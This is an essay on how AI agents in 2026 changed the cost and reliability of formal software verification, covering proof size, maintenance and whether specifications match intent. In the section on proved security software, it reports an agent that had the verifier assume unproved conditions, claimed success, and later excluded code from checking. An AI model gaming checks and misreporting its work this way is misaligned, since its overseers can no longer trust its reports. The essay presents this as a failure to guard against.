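Optimists were right about how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level in about two years, and by late 2026 it could do more than that. They also suggested that within two years an AI might turn a specification into verified software in an afternoon. De Moura's ten agents came close, producing a small programming language with proofs in a weekend. But Goldhaber and Omohundro's hopeful scenario, in which verified replacements make the world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear",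 has not happened. In one month of 2026, Mozilla still fixed hundreds of security bugs in Firefox.

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream, but this has not yet happened. In July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still described verification at scale as something that AI could make practical. *AI with Authority*, written by a specialist in formal methods, does not claim that other researchers could get the same results.

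## How large and how costly machine-written proofs are

For decades, proving software correct took a great deal of labour. Verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 23 lines of proof for each line of code. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives eight lines of proof for each line of code.

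*lf-lean*, published in February 2026 by the formal-methods company Theorem, collects similar figures for large projects from 2008 to 2022. The median team verified about 2,558 lines of code per person-year, while seL4's rate works out to 435. Theorem cites industry figures showing that ordinary programmers write 50,000 to 100,000 lines a year. By these figures, verifying code took roughly 20 to 40 times as long as writing it.

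In 2026, AI agents took over most of the proof writing in several large projects. People now spend much less time on each proof, but the proofs are larger, and the computing needed to write, check and repair them costs money.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem released the results of a joint project. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

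All of these libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software. Each has at least one harness, a small function that passes bytes from a fuzzer to the library, for example as a file to open.

*Pre-QED* (2026) describes how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V processors.
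2. A tool combines this program with a formal description of RISC-V instructions and Linux processes, and with the requirement that the program never crashes. This produces the statement to prove, and nobody writes any part of it by hand.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

The statement has this form:

for every input d smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally when it runs on d.

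Exiting normally means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code), as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. Memory-safety errors matter most here. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to them.

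A 64-megabyte file has about 500 million bits, so the theorem covers more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs. The fuzzers that tested lean-zip for 19 hours tried fewer than 2²⁷ inputs.

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and drafted fixes for them. Some of these bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. As a hypothetical example, suppose a program reserves 100 bytes of memory for every byte of input and calculates the total as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2³² − 1. To prove that the program never writes outside its memory, Claude would have to show that 100n is less than 2³² for every permitted input length n. In attempting the proof, Claude would find that this fails when n reaches 42,949,673, because the total wraps round to 4 and the program reserves only four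 bytes but writes far more.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, names one real case, a buffer overflow in the XML-parsing library libexpat. It also gives the main reason for working on compiled code, which is that nobody has to rewrite existing software in a language designed for verification. Another advantage is that the proof is about the instructions the processor executes, so a compiler bug can't make it irrelevant.

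However, the proof covers only that compiled program. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor, so they run a different compiled version of libexpat, which has no proof. Their users still benefit from the bug fixes, because those change the source code that everyone compiles.

OpenNET lists further limits of the theorems, which don't cover faults that arise when several threads run at once, faults in code that a program loads while it is running, or misbehaving hardware. The description of Linux is also a model that might differ from the real system.

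The harness also limits what a theorem covers. Suppose a library has functions to open, read and close an image, and its harness always calls them in that order. If the library crashes when a program closes the same image twice, the theorem is still true, because the harness never does this. *Pre-QED* makes this criticism and proposes "verification harnesses" that model every legal way of using a library. This would give much stronger theorems, but someone has to decide which uses are legal, and *Pre-QED* checked its harnesses by hand.

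Claude also proved two results that go beyond the absence of crashes. It proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published description of the zlib format. It also used Rust to write an interpreter for part of Python, and proved that the interpreter matches a formal account of how Python behaves. To check that account against the standard version of Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining programs, at least 850, differed only in edge cases that were already known.

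### Programs that do several things at once

Most of the libraries' harnesses are sequential. Concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once and share memory, have always been much harder to verify because the threads' steps can interleave in many ways. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and eight such threads in more than 10⁶⁶.

A method called separation logic avoids going through these possibilities. Every piece of memory has an owner, and the proof about a thread may rely only on memory the thread owns. Shared memory belongs to a lock, which has an invariant about that memory. A thread that takes the lock receives the memory and may assume the invariant, but must restore it before releasing the lock.

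If a lock protects the balance in the example where two programs each saw £100 and then withdrew £80, each program has to hold the lock from when it checks the balance until it withdraws the money. A program that releases the lock in between has no valid proof, because it can no longer assume that the balance is £100. The proof covers one program at a time and holds whatever the other one does.

The leading version of this method is Iris, a large library of Rocq proofs. Experts can spend hours or days on a single Iris lemma. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested whether an ordinary coding agent could write these proofs. Earlier AI provers had followed a strategy designed by people, such as choosing one proof step at a time. They had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, few of which involved concurrency.

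Kan and colleagues let the agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, choose how to prove each lemma. Their system, Aria, controls only what the agent may submit. It blocks any edit that adds an axiom, imports another module or uses Rocq's command for skipping a proof. After each attempt, the kernel checks the file and Aria confirms that the agent hasn't dropped or altered a lemma. If the check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again, up to 30 times.

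The agent proved every lemma that Kan and colleagues gave it:

- all 4,257 in the four core modules of Iris;
- all 217 in a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries;
- all 318 in a library about regular languages, where earlier AI provers had managed about one in eight;
- 72 that nobody had yet carried over from Iris to its Lean version.

This is strong evidence that AI can write difficult proofs once somebody has stated the lemmas, but weaker evidence about how it would do on a new project. Iris's developers had already chosen the definitions and broken the subject into lemmas, each provable from the ones before it, and finding such a breakdown is a large part of an expert's work. Iris has also been public since 2015, so Claude's training data may have included many of the original proofs. Claude had no Lean proofs of the 72 Lean lemmas to copy, but Rocq proofs of the same facts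 existed.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), two operating-system researchers at MIT, have since used AI on a project where nobody had prepared the lemmas. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system that was not designed for verification. It runs on eight processor cores at once, with interrupts and a disk controller that writes to memory by itself.

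Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. To prove this, they had to show that the kernel handles memory, files, interrupts and sudden power cuts correctly, because mishandling any of them could change the output. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and another in the official formal description of RISC-V.

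The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. Claude wrote the proofs, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the approach in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. This suggests that experts now spend their time on design instead of proofs, and it is unclear how well someone with less experience would do.

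The theorem leaves out two important kinds of property. It does not guarantee that the system ever responds, so a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy it. A proof that something eventually happens is called a liveness proof. Instead of writing one for xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it produces output. The theorem also does not rule out one process learning another's secrets.

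Distributed systems, in which separate machines cooperate over a network, add further difficulties. Messages can arrive late, out of order or not at all, and one machine can fail while the others carry on. Liveness also matters more, because machines that wait for each other forever are as useless as crashed ones. People have proved such systems correct by hand. The IronFleet project, for example, proved safety and liveness for several protocols, including one that lets machines agree on a value when some of them fail. Kan and colleagues list several distributed systems that people have verified with Iris, but they did not test Aria on any of them. Their results and the xv6 project show that AI has made concurrency on a single machine much cheaper to verify, but the cost of verifying distributed systems remains uncertain.

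### Deciding once what counts as correct

Even if proofs cost nothing, people would still have to say what each program should do. If every new program needs its own specification, human work grows in proportion to the amount of code. Theorem argues in *lf-lean* that for some tasks this work can stay constant as the code grows.

One approach is to write a program that produces specifications. Translating code from one language to another is a good example, because a translation is correct if it does the same thing as the original. People can check the specification-writing program once and then use it for any number of translations. Theorem thinks this also works for making code faster or tidying it up, since neither should change what the code does.

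Theorem had AI agents translate *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq into Lean. The book contains 1,276 definitions and theorem statements, and over 90% of them depend on earlier ones. For each statement, an agent wrote a Lean version, and an existing tool converted it back into Rocq. The agent then had to prove that the converted version was equivalent to the original.

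Theorem's specifications require a statement and its translation to be equivalent and also to match part by part. Two data types are equivalent if there are functions from each to the other that undo one another, so a type with the values "yes" and "no" is equivalent to one with the values 1 and 0. All true statements are equivalent by this test, so without the part-by-part requirement, a model could translate a statement that a compiler is correct as "True", provided the compiler was correct.

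Agents translated 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. The other 39 were held up by six very difficult ones. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents finished the rest.

Dividing up the work was essential. When agents tried to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, each extra dependency cut the number of successes to about a third, and they never succeeded with more than nine dependencies. Theorem instead gave them the finished translations of earlier statements, so an agent only had to translate the new one. Rocq confirmed that the translations fitted together.

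The claim that oversight stays constant holds for what Theorem tested, because nobody had to decide 1,276 times what a correct translation was. But it applies only where existing code already defines the right behaviour. A new feature has no older version to match, and a bug in the original program will also be in the translation, where the proof won't catch it because it only shows that the two programs agree.

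The amount of human work on difficult proofs also didn't stay constant. If one statement in about 200 always needed a person, a project 100 times as large would need about 1,500 hours of help instead of 15. Longer statements might increase this further, since Theorem rated 93% of the shortest ones as easy but none of those with 20 lines or more. Better models have appeared since February 2026 and would presumably need less help, though the amount might still grow with project size.

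Theorem also says that its method was more than 350 times faster than human verification. The saving in labour is clearly large, but the exact figure is unreliable. Nobody translated the textbook by hand for comparison. Theorem estimated that people would have taken 2.5 years to write the proofs, based on the median of 2,558 lines of code a year. At that rate, the roughly 6,000 lines of the textbook's statements would take 2.3 years, but the roughly 25,000 lines of the Lean translation would take nearly ten. The 15 hours cover only the six difficult statements and leave out the time Theorem spent building its tools.

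### Longer proofs for less work

In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, Smith (2026) puts the project with Anthropic at 180 million lines of proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion. The lower figure fits better with OpenNET's report that a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof. At that rate, 239 such programs would need about 143 million lines.

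That is 33 lines of proof per instruction. seL4's ratio is per line of C, and one line of C often becomes more than one instruction. In xv6, 6,657 lines of C and assembly become 8,725 instructions, or about 1.3 per line. At that rate, Claude wrote about 44 lines of proof per line of C. This conversion is rough because the rate depends on the code and the compiler.

| Project | Code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | What the proof shows |
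|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 | The kernel does what its specification requires |
| Typical program in the 123-library project | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | about 44 | The harness never crashes on inputs below 64 megabytes |
| lf-lean | 25,000 lines of Lean | 215,000 | about 9 | Each translated statement is equivalent to the original |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 240 | The kernel keeps its invariants, and certain commands give the right output |

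Claude's proofs about the libraries are nearly twice as long as seL4's for the same amount of code, although they prove much less. The xv6 proof is about ten times as long as seL4's, partly because it follows the hardware through every stage of every instruction.

The machine-written proof of xv6 took people far less work than the handwritten proof of seL4, though ten times as many lines would have meant far more work by hand. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on all 102 days, they spent about 15 minutes on each line of xv6, compared with half a working day for each line of seL4. The number of lines in a proof is no longer a fair guide to how long people worked on it.

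The checker makes a language model's mistakes harmless, but each failed attempt still costs money in computing. In *lf-lean*, the agents wrote about 7 million lines of Rocq to produce 215,000 lines of finished proof, though some of the difference comes from repeated translations of the same statements.

### What it costs to check Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest example of what it takes to write and check a very large proof. It has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. A group at Imperial College London has funding until 2029 for a human-led version, but that version would at first assume some deep results from the 1980s without proving them.

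Claude took 11 days in August 2026 to write the proof and produced about six billion output tokens, according to Anthropic. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) That is about 460 tokens for each line of the finished proof. Anthropic used an internal model, but at an example price of $25 per million, the output tokens would cost $150,000. The text that the agents read would cost extra.

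Dozens of agents worked in parallel. In earlier attempts, the agents had lost track of what the others were doing. The successful attempt used a shared platform called Prove2Me, which charts all the statements still to be proved and shows which depend on which. An agent can work on one statement while assuming the statements it depends on, which other agents prove at the same time.

A false statement on the chart could waste a lot of computing, since an agent might search indefinitely for a proof that doesn't exist. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before work on it began. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an example from the last day, when one agent approved a false lemma. Another agent worked through a particular case, found a counterexample and blocked the lemma before any agent tried to prove it.

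When the platform marked the theorem as proved, it had only checked each proof separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were true. This alone would not rule out circular reasoning, in which A is proved from B and B from A. The team had to compile all 29,511 theorems as a single project, which would fail if anything was missing or rested on an extra axiom. They then used the Comparator tool to confirm that Claude had proved the right statement, and rechecked the whole proof with a separately written checker.

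Compiling everything from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GB of memory. On eight equally fast cores, it would take about three days, even with enough memory.

Checking the proof still costs far less than writing it. The proof took 11 days to write and six hours to check, and checking doesn't need an AI. But Anthropic pays for the writing only once, while everyone who wants to confirm the result for themselves has to pay to check it.

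The proof could be much smaller. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Agents duplicated work because they proved each theorem in isolation. This made it easy for many of them to work at once, but nobody combined the duplicates afterward. Human authors have a strong reason to avoid repetition because they have to write and maintain every line themselves.

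### When the code changes

Most useful software changes all the time, and every change can break a proof. Keeping proofs up to date was one of De Millo and colleagues' main objections, and it may now take more work than writing them.

Suppose a bank has a proof that no balance ever falls below zero, and then decides to allow overdrafts of up to £500. A programmer needs to change only the one line that refuses large withdrawals. But the invariant "the balance is at least 0" is now false, and the proofs that relied on it no longer hold, including the proof that interest never reduces a balance. Somebody has to replace the invariant with "the balance is at least −500" and find and repair all the proofs that used the old one. An AI can do much of this work, but the bank has to decide what it now wants to be true about interest.

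Even changes that don't affect what a program does can break a proof that relies on an SMT solver. Lean FRO says this is one reason de Moura, who had earlier created the solver Z3, began work on Lean.

People have kept large proofs up to date by hand. Microsoft Research's *Project Everest* describes dozens of researchers and engineers who worked on about 600,000 lines of code and proofs for secure communication software, which they rebuilt and rechecked hundreds of times a day. Only a well-funded project can afford so many experts. A full check of the Fermat proof takes nearly six hours, so a machine could do only four a day. But engineers don't have to recheck a whole proof after each change. They can recheck just the parts it affects, which is one advantage of dividing a proof into small pieces.

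The Fermat proof also provides a rare measurement of upkeep. Lean and Mathlib change regularly, and the team moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33. The move changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 files (19% of the total) needed individual repair. This happened even though the theorem stayed the same and each file already contained automatically generated text meant to shield it from changes elsewhere. Proofs about software have to be maintained through updates like this and also through changes to the software's code and specification.

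These proofs may be unusually fragile. About 11,700 of the files set their own limits on how much computing Lean may use, and some have no limit, which suggests that many proofs only just work. Claude wrote them to be accepted once, and nobody had asked for proofs that would be easy to maintain. If agents wrote shorter proofs with shared lemmas, an update might break fewer of them. An agent that broke a shared lemma could also break every proof that uses it, but it would only have to fix the lemma.

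AI may also make proofs so easy to repair that their fragility doesn't matter much, as lean-zip suggests. Theorem's approach could help too when a change only makes a program faster. If the old program meets its specification, and an agent proves that the new one gives the same output for every input, then the new one also meets the specification, and nobody has to change the old proof. This doesn't work for a change that is meant to alter the program's behaviour, like the bank's overdraft.

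### How to settle the dispute about cost

Keles thinks that AI has now made formal verification mainstream, and points to the number of new companies and to the interest from the developers of popular coding tools. This shows that many people expect verification to be worth its price, but not whether it is. For a program that stays in use, the total cost is roughly:

S + P + n × (s + p + k)

Writing the specification costs S and the first proof costs P. The program then changes n times. Each time, updating the specification costs s, repairing the proof costs p and checking it again costs k.

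The projects of 2026 show that P has fallen a great deal, at least in human labour. For software that changes often, the other terms may matter more. Suppose the specification and first proof cost £100,000 and the program changes 500 times a year. Upkeep costs £10,000 a year, a tenth of the initial cost, if each change adds £20, but £200,000 a year, twice the initial cost, if each change adds £400.

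Researchers could use the change histories of open-source projects to measure how much work it takes to maintain proofs as code changes. A team could verify 50 widely used libraries as they were two years ago, then have AI agents apply the real changes one by one and repair the proofs. The team would record the computing cost and the hours people spent, including time on specifications.

The team should choose the libraries at random before it starts and report the ones it fails to verify. Otherwise the results would cover only the software that is easiest to prove correct. The team should also include some concurrent and distributed programs. People who don't know which bugs users later reported should write the specifications.

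A fair comparison needs a second team with the same budget that uses AI to test and review the same libraries without proving anything. Each team could then count the bugs from those two years that it had caught. If proofs caught many more serious bugs, a company could use the difference to decide whether to pay for them. If testing and review did nearly as well, proofs would make sense mainly for software where a single missed bug is extremely expensive.

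## Whether the specification says what people want

AI has cut the work of writing proofs far more than the work of deciding what to prove. A proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification, and if an AI writes the specification as well as the program and the proof, the mistake may go unnoticed.

### How a specification goes wrong

A specification can be too weak. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a function that should return the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every element of the result is in both lists and that no element appears in the result twice. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that every element found in both lists is in the result.

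The assumptions in a specification can be impossible to satisfy, and then any conclusion follows from them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. A lecture from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, gives a shorter example, a theorem named "primes are odd" that assumes the prime is 4, though 4 is not prime.

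Contradictory demands on the output are less dangerous. If a specification requires a number to be both positive and negative, no program can meet it, so any attempt at a proof will fail.

A specification can also be wrong. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user might want to keep a single 2 and get 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might want to drop every number that appears more than once and get 1, 3, 4. If the AI picks the wrong meaning, the proof guarantees the unwanted result for every list.

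Finally, a specification can leave out something that matters. For example, if a messaging app's specification requires only that every message reach its recipient unchanged, an app that also sends a copy to a stranger would satisfy it.

### Defects in proved security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports several such failures in real code. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents write most of a roughly 78,000-line collection of security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with a verifier. The verifier proved all 49,280 conditions it generated, but the software still had serious defects.

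One error was in the code for SSH (Secure Shell), which derives its encryption keys by combining four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them, and every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation of the protocol, the opening exchange worked because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the faulty program would have communicated without error, so the test needed software that somebody else had written.

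Another defect was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The scheme comes in several sizes, but the code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Official test examples for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The specification was also incomplete, because the proofs covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. Almost any encoder that avoided such errors would have passed.

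The verifier proved that the collection's code for hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange function matches a mathematical model. For all the post-quantum schemes and most of the protocol code, it proved only that the code has no run-time errors. None of the proofs covered timing, so Philipp used separate tools to test whether running times leaked secrets.

The agent also reduced what the verifier had to check when it could not find a proof. In one early version, the agent had the verifier assume the conditions it had failed to prove, then reported success. Philipp noticed this and forbade it. The agent later excluded code from verification in many places. Philipp could not ban that too, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

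The proofs were still worth having. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the work on FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had taken about six weeks to write a comparable program and proof. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a team could save most of the labour and use some of the saved time to compare specifications with the published standards. The tests need the same scrutiny, since an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into each.

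### Finding bugs and establishing correctness

Formal methods can be useful even when the specification is doubtful. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into formal languages and look for faults. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes.

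Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they distinguish finding bugs from showing that code is correct. A programmer can confirm a suspected bug by looking at the real code, so a mistake in the formal version wastes only a little time. But a successful proof shows that the program is correct only if the formal version matches the program and the specification matches what people want.

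An AI that writes a formal model of a program may leave out how the program handles some error, and a proof about the model won't reveal the omission. In one test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a database, uses a protocol called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Leading AI systems scored close to 100% on the syntax of such models but only about 46% on whether the models matched the real code.

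For ordinary programs, a good solution to this problem is to produce the formal version mechanically. Anthropic and Theorem did this by generating their theorems about 123 libraries directly from the compiled code. A check that takes less work is to run the formal version and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

Even when a program is translated mechanically, somebody still has to decide what to prove about it. For a queue that several threads share, the theorem depends on whether they require items to leave in the order they arrived, whether they allow for the computer running out of memory, and which operations they treat as happening in a single step.

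### From a request to a specification

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". To close it, he proposes intent formalisation, in which an AI turns an informal request into specifications that a machine can check. These needn't be complete. He describes a range of options:

- tests, each of which gives the right output for one input;
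- conditions that the program checks while it runs;
- logical conditions that a verifier proves for every input;
- specialised languages in which the specification is complete enough to generate the program.

Users can choose according to how much reliability they need. Where the need is greatest, a system called 3DGen turned written descriptions of 20 network formats into formal specifications. A verified tool then used those specifications to generate the code that reads messages in each format.

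The hard part is telling whether the specification is right. Lahiri points out that only the user can judge this, so the AI should ask as few questions as possible and make each one informative. His group's system, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If a user asks for the shared elements of two lists, the system might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers "no", it discards every program that keeps the repeated 2.

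In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also depends on differences between the candidates. If every candidate reflects the same misreading of the request, nothing prompts the system to ask about it.

Partial specifications can catch bugs that tests miss. Researchers had AI systems write conditions on the outputs of functions in large Java projects, and these conditions caught one in eight of a set of real bugs. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes bugs from real projects where a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from the repaired code but the project's own tests do not. So an imperfect specification can still improve on current practice, provided nobody assumes the proof guarantees everything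 they wanted.

### Testing a specification with examples

A specification can be tested before the program exists. It should accept a correct output and reject a corrupted version of it. The common elements of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 are 2 and 3. GPT-4's specification accepts this output, but it also accepts the empty list, which reveals the mistake. Lahiri reports that automated tests of this kind found the flaw the expert reviewers had missed.

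Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used this idea to measure how well AI agents write specifications. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each problem, the agent had to write one condition for valid inputs and another for correct outputs. The table illustrates the four kinds of test with the task of finding a number's first position in a sorted list. Positions start at 0, and the answer is −1 if the number isn't there.

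| What the test contains | Example | A mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A valid input | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The specification forbids repeated numbers |
| An invalid input | 3, 2, 3 | The specification doesn't require the list to be sorted |
| A correct output | Find 24 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30: −1 | The specification doesn't allow "not found" |
| A wrong output | Find 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30: 3 | The specification allows any position of the number, not only the first |

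Many of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs came from "hacks", in which contestants try to break each other's programs. Each problem had more than 200 tests on average, and the agents saw only three of them.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, while three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Without the tests for overly weak specifications, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77%.

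Writing a specification was often harder for these models than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve 153 of the 187 problems in Python for which it had written a wrong specification. Some of this difference may be because the specification language is much less common than Python. When they asked the model to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 wrong ones, so a project that relies on an AI judge to confirm that a specification is faithful may accept wrong ones too.

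Some specifications can't be tested by running them. "n is a perfect square" means that some natural number k satisfies k² = n. A computer can't try every natural number, but it can try every k from 0 to n, which gives the same answer. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) pair each natural but unrunnable condition with one that a computer can run, and prove that the two agree on all valid inputs. Testing the runnable condition then also tests the natural one.

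Wang and colleagues prepared 3,037 problems in this form and used test results as the reward in training. Their 27-billion-parameter model wrote an acceptable specification at the first attempt on 65.7% of 300 new problems, up from 4.5% before training. Claude Opus 5, the best of the general-purpose models they tried, scored 57.7%. With four attempts, the trained model produced an acceptable specification for 84.3% of the problems.

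"Acceptable" here means that a specification passed the tests and satisfied AI judges. Wang and colleagues had experts check 100 of the accepted specifications, and the experts confirmed 90. All the errors were in the conditions for valid inputs. The experts also reviewed the 300 problems themselves, which had passed similar checks, and found errors in 21. In nine cases, both conditions contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they agreed could not reveal it.

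An error rate of one in ten is low enough for the results to be useful if people review them, but too high to rely on them without review. If a program has 50 functions and each specification has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.5%. The problems were also short and self-contained, and they came with many known answers, which most real software lacks.

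Another method needs no examples. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had an AI translate provisions of Texas law into logic, then back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, at least one step may have changed the meaning, but the translation may still be wrong even if they agree, because the same misreading can persist through every step. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that two different translations can also both be reasonable, because many English sentences are ambiguous. Only the person who wrote the sentence can then choose between them.

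### Mathematical statements

Even in mathematics, a paper that comes with Lean code may not have a formal proof of its main result. Mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to get the formal statement right, because mathematicians already write precisely and largely agree on what their terms mean.

According to Xena, 290 of the results in the mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 have Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but anyone who assumed it did would have been wrong about one time in eight.

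A competent reader can usually spot this kind of mismatch quickly, but it is much harder when the statement depends on long definitions, as in the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, states the theorem in a single sentence: a finite simple group either belongs to one of three kinds (the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups and the groups of Lie type) or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents directed by the company's staff produced a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

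Understanding what the theorem means requires reading the definitions, but not those 43.1 million lines. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Lean's main library doesn't have. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and considered the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

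The proof is good evidence against only some mistakes in the definitions. If a faulty definition replaced one of the sporadic groups with a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any proof of it. But the theorem would still be true if a definition were too broad and let extra groups onto the list, or if the definition of "simple" covered too few groups. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look for definitions that make the theorem too easy to prove.

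An unproved conjecture lacks even this evidence. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library.

### A limit on faithful translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that translating English faithfully into Lean is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can do this for all programs.

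They start by separating two tasks. In one, people have already written a correct statement in Lean, and the AI may prove it in any way it likes. In the other, the AI has to translate a whole text into Lean, including its definitions and arguments, without changing the meaning. Success at the first task doesn't show that the original argument was correct. For example, they gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

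Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. At one point the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. The mismatch matters to people who want to learn from the written argument, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee about the theorem.

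Their argument about the halting problem concerns the other task, translating a whole text. Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r has a value only if such an n exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, there is no such n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. However, Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts it. The translation has given a value to a number that doesn't exist.

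Bastounis and colleagues say that a faithful translator must refuse such a case. To know when to refuse, it has to decide whether this is true:

∃n ∀x₁ … ∀xₖ p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) ≠ 0

Earlier work showed that any computer program can be encoded as a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. The question then becomes whether the program runs forever on some input.

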